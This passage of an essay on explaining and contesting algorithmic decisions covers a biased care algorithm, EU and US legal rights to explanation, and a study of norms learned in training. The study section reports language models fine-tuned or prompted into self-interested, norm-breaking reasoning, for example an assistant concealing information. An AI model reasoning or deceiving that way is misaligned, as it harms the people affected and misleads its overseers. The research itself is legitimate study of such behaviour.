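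No patient could have made this comparison. The researchers could because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, along with the patients' later health, which they describe as a rare opportunity. The manufacturer had far more data. After the researchers contacted it, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

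The doctors who made the later enrolment decisions did not correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

Coston proposes a statistical test that could catch some bad targets before anyone uses the model. It compares how well the model predicts an acceptable outcome with how well it predicts one it should not predict. In an admissions example, the test established that the model predicted acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not establish this for race. Coston sees such a failure as a reason for developers to reconsider what to predict, or whether to predict it at all. But someone has to name the unacceptable outcome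 beforehand, and a company that considered cost a fair measure of need would have had no reason to name cost.

### Norms that a model learns in training

A target is usually written down somewhere, but the norms a model has picked up from its training data are harder to find. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such norms deliberately and then trace them. They used three fairly small models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B) and Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday conduct. The rules come from places such as a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

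The researchers compared each original model with two fine-tuned versions. The norm-following version was trained on the dataset's rules about fairness and cheating, and the norm-breaking version on contrasting, mostly self-interested rules and actions written by another AI model. On 1,819 test examples, the original LLaMA gave answers that matched both the dataset's norms and its own stated rule 90.3% of the time. The norm-breaking version did so 18.9% of the time, and in another 63.4% of cases it broke the norms but acted consistently with the rule it had stated. The norm-following version also scored below the original, at 67.4%.

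The models also faced 100 dilemmas, variations on two stories. In one, a personal assistant discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner. In the other, an administrator finds that someone got a position through favouritism. The model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information and explain why. It did this with no extra instructions, with a system prompt that encouraged fairness and honesty, and with one that encouraged breaking those norms. A system prompt contains standing instructions, which in a real service the operator would often write.

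Two of the researchers read a sample of 180 answers from each model, about 20 for every combination of training and prompt, and classified the reasons. These were the results for LLaMA:

- With no extra instructions, the baseline cited rules or professional limits in 40% of answers and moral principles in another 40%. The norm-breaking version gave self-interested reasons in 85%, or about 17 answers out of 20.
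- With the prompt for honesty and fairness, all three versions cited moral principles every time.
- With the norm-breaking prompt, even the baseline gave self-interested reasons in 85% of answers.

The results for the other models were less clear. About 65% of the norm-breaking Pixtral's answers were self-interested, but Pixtral often wrote incoherent or contradictory text. Norm-breaking training affected Qwen less, and about 70% of its answers still appealed to moral principles. Samples of 20 are too small for fine comparisons.

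Still, self-interested reasons reached 85% in LLaMA once through fine-tuning and once through a prompt, and different companies may be responsible for each. Someone harmed by an agent's lie could not tell from the agent's reasons alone whether to complain to the company that trained it or the one that wrote its instructions. They would need the prompt and a record of the training.

The experiment also contains a dispute over norms. Nguyen and colleagues designed the dilemmas so that concealing the information was the safe choice, because it protected privacy or confidentiality, but their discussion of the results treats the norm-breaking LLaMA's concealment as the misaligned choice and the baseline's openness as the good one. Each view has some merit. A user whose assistant reveals a secret could object, and so could the partner it hides one from, and an account of how the model chose would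 satisfy neither.

### The system as a proxy actor

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to show that an auditor could trace a model's stated reasons to its training data. They counted words linked to self-interest and to concern for others, and found that words common in the training text were also common in the models' answers. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. "Protect reputation" was the leading norm-breaking phrase in all three models.

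The researchers also ranked phrases by how well they distinguished norm-following from norm-breaking text. The ranking in the answers was roughly the reverse of the ranking in the training data, with correlations of about −0.7. So the general vocabulary carried over, but the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of text in the training data were often not the ones that did so in the answers.

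The norm-breaking examples also came from a single AI model, were 2.3 times as long as the norm-following ones and had a much larger vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the norms from that of the style. And they knew what each model had been trained on, whereas an auditor would have to work out which of several possible datasets had led to a strange answer.

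Nguyen and colleagues fit this tracing into Bovens's framework of accountability by treating the AI system as a "proxy actor". An AI system has no legal personality and cannot carry responsibility, but it can produce a statement of reasons. A forum could examine that statement as the system's account and use it to find the people responsible, who might have selected the data, fine-tuned the model or written the prompt. The researchers present this as an auditing method and say explicitly that it does not make the system a moral agent.

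The study acknowledges that a model's stated reasons may not match the process behind its action, but replies that forums judge the account an actor offers, since they cannot see into people's heads either. That is true, but a forum can usually test a person's account against other evidence and impose consequences if it turns out to be false. The proxy actor has nothing to lose, and a single prompt made every coded LLaMA answer sound principled. The study did not test how a model's account holds up under questioning, because each model gave its reasons once, without follow-up questions.

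In the same study, the norm-breaking models tended to state their position explicitly and consistently. A clear, coherent defence of a harmful act is harder for an affected person to contest than a vague or contradictory one, and it may more easily mislead a forum that rewards good reasoning.

### Giving people the justification

Kolářová and Schmude want the organisation behind the system to give affected people justifications as well as explanations. They define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide the use of the system. They distinguish this from text that a system generates to rationalise a single decision, so the rationales in the LLaMA experiment would not count as justifications.

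The proposal has four design principles. A justification should be normative, describing the values and intentions behind the system and leaving its mechanics to the explanation. It should be argumentative, giving the views of more than one party. It should be challengeable, inviting disagreement instead of reading like a manual. And it should be relational, suited to the relationship between the organisation and the reader.

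Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system that the Austrian employment agency AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One of their two sample sheets addresses whether misclassification could harm the people concerned, and gives information on both sides. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution said had guided the system's development. They suggest that a further sheet could report whether the system followed those principles in practice, and jobseekers would probably want to read that sheet most.

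Such justifications could help people choose where to complain. A jobseeker who accepts the agency's aims but thinks it has put her in the wrong group can ask for a review of her case. If she thinks the agency should not ration help by predicted employability at all, a review will not help, and she may need a court or a political campaign. Knowing the aims may also lead some people to accept a decision that went against them. Kolářová and Schmude cite a project in which the people affected helped choose the priorities of a system for distributing donated food, and became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere.

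Acceptance is a risky measure of success, though, because an organisation can write a justification that satisfies its readers while hiding discrimination. Kolářová and Schmude recognise this risk and insist that justifications be accompanied by explanations. They also want public institutions to be mainly responsible for checking whether a system is legitimate. In their position paper, they leave it to later studies to find out what affected people want to know and whether that information helps them contest a decision.

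The care programme shows how much a justification depends on evidence. A hospital could have written a sincere and balanced sheet about using cost to measure need, mentioning both the savings and the risk of missing sick patients. But the sheet would have left out the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions unless somebody had compared the health of patients with the same score.

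## What must an operator in the European Union tell a person who objects?

In the European Union, a person refused a loan can demand some of the evidence the lender holds. That right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

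The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data. This is usually the operator. A credit agency that produces scores and sells them to banks is also a controller, which matters because the bank often doesn't know how the agency calculated a score.

### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person then also has a right to more information. To get it, a refused applicant has to establish that a machine made the decision, and a company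 can often reply that somebody else made it.

A lender turned down a woman, known in the court case as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to court.

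The German court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU ruled against the agency, holding that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not have done so because lenders generally do not have that information.

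Under this ruling, the Finnish customer whom Svea Ekonomi refused could now take his questions to the outside scoring service if the lender relied heavily enough on the score. This may be hard to prove, because the CJEU set no percentage and an applicant seldom knows how often a bank lends to people with low scores. A bank that also looks at income might say the score was only one factor, and the applicant would need the bank's records to show otherwise.

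### What the explanation has to contain

If Article 22 covers the decision, Article 15 entitles the applicant to a copy of the data about her and, under Article 15(1)(h), to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The controller normally has a month to reply. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information was meaningful, and the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the disagreement.

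A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court considered too little for her to understand her score. The court's decision was final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the agency had already done enough, so CK took the city to court.

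By then there was another problem. According to the information that Dun & Bradstreet had given her, CK had very good credit. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false, and it asked the CJEU whether she had to be able to check it. An expert whom the court had appointed thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
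- the mathematical formula
- the value she was given for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify the rest.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result, so that they can understand which of their data it used. The description must be concise, easy to find and in plain language, however complex the system is. The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a decision to properly exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to give their point of view and contest it.

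The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" helped CK in particular. Neither a general leaflet about credit scoring nor an accurate account of some other profile would meet it. If the agency had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she had a right to see the profile it had sent and to have the difference explained.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a controller cannot satisfy Article 15(1)(h) merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. This stops a company from complying with a page of coefficients that hardly any customer could use. But the expert had wanted the formula to check the company's account, and a short plain-language summary is much harder to check.

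For profiling like CK's, the CJEU also suggested a counterfactual explanation. It said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The ruling permits this kind of explanation but does not require it. Its value to CK would depend on which changes the agency described. The CJEU referred to variations in the personal data taken into account, which on a natural reading means all of them. If the agency told her only what a higher income would have done, she would have advice for her next application, but she would not learn whether a man with the same record would have got the phone.

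CK can check her own data because Article 15 entitles her to a copy. The ruling does not let her rerun the model with other inputs, as Stewart proposes, or see other customers' scores. If she doubts the explanation, she has to persuade a regulator or a court to investigate whether it is accurate.

She also has no clear right to a justification. If the agency counted her address against her, it must tell her so, but the ruling does not require it to explain why an address should count. The GDPR requires controllers to process data fairly and to be able to demonstrate that they do, and its recitals call for appropriate statistical methods and measures against discrimination. In practice, a regulator is better placed than an applicant to demand that controllers demonstrate this. German law goes a little further by allowing lenders to use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant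 and do not consist solely of addresses. However, the court that referred OQ's case seriously doubted whether this law was compatible with Article 22, because it regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### When the operator claims a trade secret

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both withheld details as trade secrets. Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. A controller that thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. A trade secret is not a reason to refuse the applicant all information.

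Companies therefore no longer judge their own claims to secrecy. They also can't easily argue that showing the material to the authority would leak it, because the authority's staff have a legal duty of confidentiality. But applicants face delays. Dun & Bradstreet lost in court in 2019, but CK was still waiting for an explanation when the CJEU ruled more than five years later, and her case then went back to Vienna. The judges left open whether a company must approach the authority as soon as it withholds something or may wait until the applicant complains. Companies would benefit from waiting, since some applicants will give up.

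### Contesting the decision

When the company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the applicant to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held in the SCHUFA ruling that a national law authorising such decisions must provide at least the same protections.

The controller has a month to tell the applicant what it has done about her request, or why it has done nothing. But Article 22(3) sets no standard for the review. An employee might read the file for two minutes and confirm the refusal, and a regulator or a court would have to decide whether that was enough. Under Article 16, the applicant can also have wrong data corrected. The correction does not oblige the bank to lend to her, but the bank would have difficulty defending a refusal that depended on the error.

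In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would set out when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI Act changes that the EU adopted in July 2026, which did not change Article 22. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both adopt the proposal before it can change an applicant's rights.

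### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many refusals are decided by a person, such as a loan officer who looks at a score and turns the applicant down. If the officer exercises real judgement, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would still cover the case, because it requires only that the operator based the decision on the system's output.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's copy of the text, sets out when an operator must explain a decision. The system used must be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Annex III also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their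 health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the system's provider to explain anything to the person, even if only the provider understands the model.

Article 86 does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual written for Austria's social affairs ministry and not binding on courts, recommends giving the main criteria and their weights, the data used, roughly how the system works and what the decision means for the person. It also recommends that the operator rate the system's influence as low, medium or high, and report whether an employee could have corrected the result and whether one did. This last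 item would be especially useful to an applicant, because it could expose a loan officer who never departs from the score. The manual suggests a deadline of one month, taken from the GDPR because the AI Act sets none.

National or EU law can make exceptions to the right. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues that Article 86 therefore does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center considers the point unsettled and advises companies to answer under both laws. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also argues that courts should read Article 86 in the light of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

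BEUC wants more from the explanation than the GDPR case provided. It thinks the explanation should show a consumer whether the operator broke the AI Act, for instance by having nobody oversee the system. The consumer could then complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but according to the AI Act Service Desk, the Act's definitions of AI systems and models cover them. If a bank's agent collects an applicant's documents and recommends a refusal, Article 86 would apply on the same terms as for a scoring model. Article 86 would not help the customer whose shopping agent bought an expensive printer, because Annex III does not list shopping. She could ask under the GDPR for any personal data in the agent's records, but a poor purchase would rarely count as a decision with a significant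 effect on her.

### When does Article 86 start to apply?

Article 113 of the AI Act sets the starting dates. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date, and none of the listed exceptions mentions Article 86. On a plain reading, the right in Article 86 has therefore applied since that date.

The difficulty is that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the rest. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply only from 2 December 2027. Those sections include Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk. They also include the operator's duty to tell people that it is using such a system, and the duties that would help it give a good explanation, such as human oversight, logs and instructions from the provider.

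Someone refused a loan in December 2026 has a right to an explanation under Article 86 only if the decision relied on a "high-risk AI system", but the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply. She could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that this is enough. When lawmakers amended Article 113 to delay the high-risk rule, they chose not to postpone Article 86. They justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and a bank needs neither to tell a customer why it refused her.

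The bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, so until it applies, nobody can be certain which systems the right covers.

The amended Article 111(2) gives the bank a stronger argument. It exempts high-risk systems from the whole regulation if they were on the market before the Chapter III date, unless their design changes significantly from then on. The exemption covers the organisations that use the systems as well as those that make them. Taken literally, it means a bank that bought its model in 2025 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

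The applicant could reply that the recitals describe this grace period as giving providers more time, and that they mention matters such as certification. It would be strange if a customer's right to an explanation depended on the age of the bank's software. Even so, the wording favours the bank, so an applicant who can use the GDPR would be safer doing so.

Official guidance has not resolved this. The Service Desk's page on Article 86 gives a short, non-binding summary of the article but not the date it starts to apply. The Commission has asked for comments on draft guidance about which systems are high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*. In January 2026, BEUC called for guidelines on Article 86 itself.

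The Austrian manual found no direct sanction for breaching Article 86, whereas a company that breaches the GDPR's rules on access and automated decisions can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover. But since the July 2026 amendment, member states must set penalties for any infringement of the AI Act, which would include a refusal to explain.

### Borrowers, platform workers and platform users

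Consumers who apply for credit have more specific rights under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and have the lender review the decision. Article 86 may therefore add even less for ordinary loans.

The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. If an automated system takes or supports a decision to suspend a rider's account or refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The rider can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the rider's rights, the platform must correct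 it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

The Digital Services Act covers online content and accounts. If a marketplace removes a trader's listing, Article 17 requires it to tell her which facts and which law or contract term it relied on, and whether it used automation. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain free of charge. The marketplace cannot leave complaints to software alone, and it must reverse its decision if her complaint gives sufficient grounds. Article 21 also lets her take the dispute to a certified settlement body, but that body cannot bind the marketplace. Articles 20 and 21 generally exempt small companies.

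These two laws are more specific than the GDPR about what must happen after someone objects. A trader who proves that her objection is justified has a right to have the decision reversed, and a rider has a right to written reasons after a review. Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not explicitly grant either right.

### A model answer

Suppose a bank's own model has refused a woman a loan of 6,000 euros without any human involvement. She writes to say that the refusal is wrong and asks for an explanation. Suppose also that Article 86 already applies and that the GDPR does not displace it. The bank, its figures and its reply are invented.

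| What the bank writes | Duty it meets |
|---|---|
| "Our credit model refused your application on 3 November 2026, and no employee took part." | GDPR Article 15(1)(h): existence of an automated decision. AI Act Article 86: role of the system |
| "You gave your explicit consent to an automated decision when you applied." | GDPR Article 22(2): identifies the exception the bank relies on |
| "The model used your monthly income (€1,900), your monthly debt payments (€820), your 14 months in your current job and two missed phone bills. We enclose a copy of all the data we hold about you." | GDPR Article 15(1) and (3): access to the data. Article 15(1)(h): which data the model used |
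| "A credit agency, whose name and address are enclosed, told us about the missed bills." | GDPR Article 15(1)(g): source of the data |
| "The model turns these facts into points, and we lend to people with at least 580. You had 540, mainly because of the missed bills and partly because of your debt payments." | GDPR Article 15(1)(h): procedure and principles actually applied. AI Act Article 86: main elements of the decision |
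| "Without the missed bills you would have had 595 points. With debt payments of €500 you would have had 582. More time in your job would not have been enough by itself." | GDPR Article 15(1)(h): the kind of explanation that the CJEU said could be sufficient |
| "You cannot apply again online for three months. We have not reported the refusal to anyone." | GDPR Article 15(1)(h): significance and consequences |
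| "We consider the exact points for each factor a trade secret. We have sent them to the data protection authority so that it can decide whether you may see them." | Dun & Bradstreet ruling: independent balancing of trade secrets |
| "If the missed bills are not yours, or you think we have misjudged you, please tell us why. A loan officer with the power to reverse the refusal will review your case." | GDPR Article 16: correction. Article 22(3): human intervention, point of view and contestation |
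| "You can also complain to the data protection authority or take us to court." | GDPR Article 15(1)(f): information about complaints. Article 79 provides the right to go to court |
| "We count missed phone bills because past customers who had missed two were three times as likely to default on a loan." | No clear duty to the applicant: this is a justification |

If the phone bills belong to someone else, the applicant has what she needs to get the refusal reconsidered. If they are hers, she may still think that a phone bill should not decide whether she gets a loan, and the bank could have left out the sentence she would want to challenge.

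## What do other legal systems require?

If an American bank had refused the woman with the missed phone bills, she would have had a right to its reasons, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. The refusal itself creates the bank's duty to explain. Under newer laws in Colorado, California and the United Kingdom, the duty depends on how much of the decision a machine made. In many countries, public authorities must give reasons because they are public authorities.

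### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

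If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the score the lender used, the name of the agency that supplied the report and a free copy of it. She can dispute an entry, such as another person's unpaid phone bill, with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. But neither act gives her the right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give a reason as short as "length of residence", without adding that the period was too short. The lender must name a factor that counted even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it does not have to tell her how. It must therefore explain its decision, but it does not have to justify it or say what would have changed it.

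The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In the 2022 circular, it said that lenders could not use a model if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the 2023 circular, it said that lenders could not just tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item was not specific and accurate. For example, if a model marked an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

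The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give specific reasons, and applicants can still sue those that don't. But applicants have lost an official statement that complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. A lender could now argue for a looser reading, although it would have to explain how it can give a specific reason that it doesn't know.

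The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July, amends the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying and on special credit programmes, but does not change the refusal notice. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that disparate impact is liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group. The CFPB now holds that the act does not cover it.

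Someone who objects to a lender's rule can still find out that the lender counted phone bills against her, but she will find it harder to argue under the act that counting them is unlawful because it mostly hurts one group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that the courts may disagree with the bureau.

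### Colorado's general rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. A system falls under the act if its output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome. A lending decision therefore remains covered when a loan officer gives weight to a system's score, though her involvement might take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

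After an adverse outcome, the operator has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The operator must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The statute does not expressly require the operator to give reasons for the outcome. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that a model had scored her and that an officer had considered the score, without telling her why the score was low.

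The state's attorney general has to fill this gap with rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the principal reasons and, like Regulation B, would not accept a reference to internal policies as a reason. A landlord who doubled a tenant's deposit because of a risk score would have to tell her the score, such as 82 out of 100, and that it came from her rental history and credit score. An employer that inferred an applicant's social class from his work history and address would have to disclose both the inference and the data behind it. However, the draft also accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, although most people could not tell from it which condition was meant.

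A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to much of it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, including a presumption that the system materially influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is a fair point about any single case, but the applicant cannot know what the reviewer was thinking, while the operator can rebut the presumption with records of an independent review.

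The October draft would also make operators name their data sources, including individual data brokers. Crenshaw wants categories such as "public records" to be enough, since a large operator may be unable to trace every supplier. A category is nearly useless, though, to someone whose file contains another person's default. She could correct the operator's copy, but she wouldn't know which broker to contact, and the broker would keep selling the error to its other customers.

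Colorado lets people correct inaccurate data, though not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for human review, which the statute defines in much more detail than Article 22(3) of the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not default to the system's output.

However, an operator has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, wants the rules to let businesses refuse a review for some high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if they disclose the criteria that led to the denial. Disclosure would be a poor substitute, because somebody like Yaojun, the vegan patient with too much iron, needs a person who can look at the evidence that he is an exception.

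An operator may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. The act also excludes fraud-prevention technology, so it may not help a claimant whom a welfare office's system flags for suspected fraud. Its main provisions do not cover most health-care organisations, and insurers subject to a separate Colorado law count as complying.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, an operator usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

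### California and the United Kingdom

California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer decisions than Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making. They don't cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. They also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Colorado's rules set no minimum size and include non-profit organisations.

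People whom California's rules do cover can learn more. Before using the system, the business must describe how it works, which categories of data affect the output and how the business would decide about someone who opted out. Afterwards, a person can ask for her result, the parameters that produced it and how the business used it. The business must also either let people opt out in advance or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An employer that uses a system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, provided that the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A company defending the personality test that Kyle Behm failed would probably claim this exception, and he would then depend on somebody checking whether the test worked.

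The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations no longer need a contract, consent or specific legal authority for most fully automated decisions, although stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must give people information about significant decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's restrictions in a similar way in November 2025.

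These safeguards apply if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The act requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. This should make it harder to claim meaningful involvement when an employee just approves every score. The act does not say how detailed the information must be. A person can still request meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, but British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling without having to follow it.

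| | US credit law | Colorado | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Refusal of credit, with or without software | Adverse outcome that a system's output materially influenced | Significant decision without real human involvement | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Explanation | Specific principal reasons | The decision and the system's role; reasons under the draft rules | Purpose, parameters, output and its use, on request | Information about the decision; the logic, on request |
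| Correcting data | Yes, in credit reports | Yes, but not scores or predictions | Yes, under the general privacy law | Yes |
| Human review | No | If commercially reasonable | Appeal or advance opt-out, with exceptions | Yes |
| Examples of exceptions | Lenders with few applications may give reasons orally | Trade secrets, fraud prevention, most health care | Smaller businesses, some hiring tools | Access may be limited to protect criminal investigations |

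None of the four gives the affected person a general right to hear why the operator's rule is acceptable.

### Reasons from public authorities

Administrative law comes closer to requiring a justification, because a public authority has to show that its decision follows from powers and criteria set by law. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and contributors from nine other legal systems discuss an invented example in which Ms Tramp applies to her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest. The authority won't let her see the program, but once she goes to court, it offers reasons written by a human.

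Article 38 of China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an authority that refuses a licence to explain why and to tell the applicant how to challenge the refusal. The article does not specify how much explanation is enough, but in the Chinese analysis, Wang cites a 2021 judgment from Zhejiang province. A housing bureau had refused a licence to sell bottled gas, repeatedly stressing that gas is flammable, explosive and toxic. The court ruled against the bureau because it had no evidence that this application failed the legal conditions. Ms Tramp's authority would likewise have to identify the legal criteria she did not meet. It would also have to show that the program had considered the factors the law requires and nothing irrelevant.

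In Wang's view, the authority could not rely on its late reasons, because Chinese rules on evidence prevent an authority from defending a decision with material it collected afterwards. If no human took part in the original decision, a human cannot supply the justification later, and the court could annul the refusal. Ms Tramp could also use Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law to reject a fully automated decision and have a person take part in a new one. The authority might keep the source code secret, but Wang argues that the factors behind the program and a general account of its logic should never count as secrets. This analysis describes the law as written, since the gas case did not involve AI.

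British courts start from a similar rule. Gordon Anthony, who wrote the British analysis, cites *Ermakov*, a 1996 case under which courts may accept later evidence that clarifies a decision but not evidence that changes its basis. A bare reference to the public interest leaves little to clarify, so reasons written for the trial would probably amount to a new decision. Anthony thinks a pragmatic judge might still let the authority explain how the program had weighed the relevant factors. If that meant revealing commercial secrets, much of the hearing might have to take place in private and without Ms Tramp.

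The bar on late reasons therefore stops a public authority from defending a mistaken refusal with a better reason it later finds in the file. The philosophical defence of justification would have allowed this. The authority might refuse the applicant again for the better reason, but it would first have to admit that this was a new decision.

### Two secret scores

American public law rests partly on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits how the government may take away someone's liberty or property. Two courts applied this guarantee to secret scores and reached opposite results.

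The Houston school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Low scores could cost teachers their jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal court found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their procedural claim to go to trial. The district admitted that it could not correct one teacher's score alone. It would have had to rerun the analysis for everyone, which was expensive and might have changed other teachers' results.

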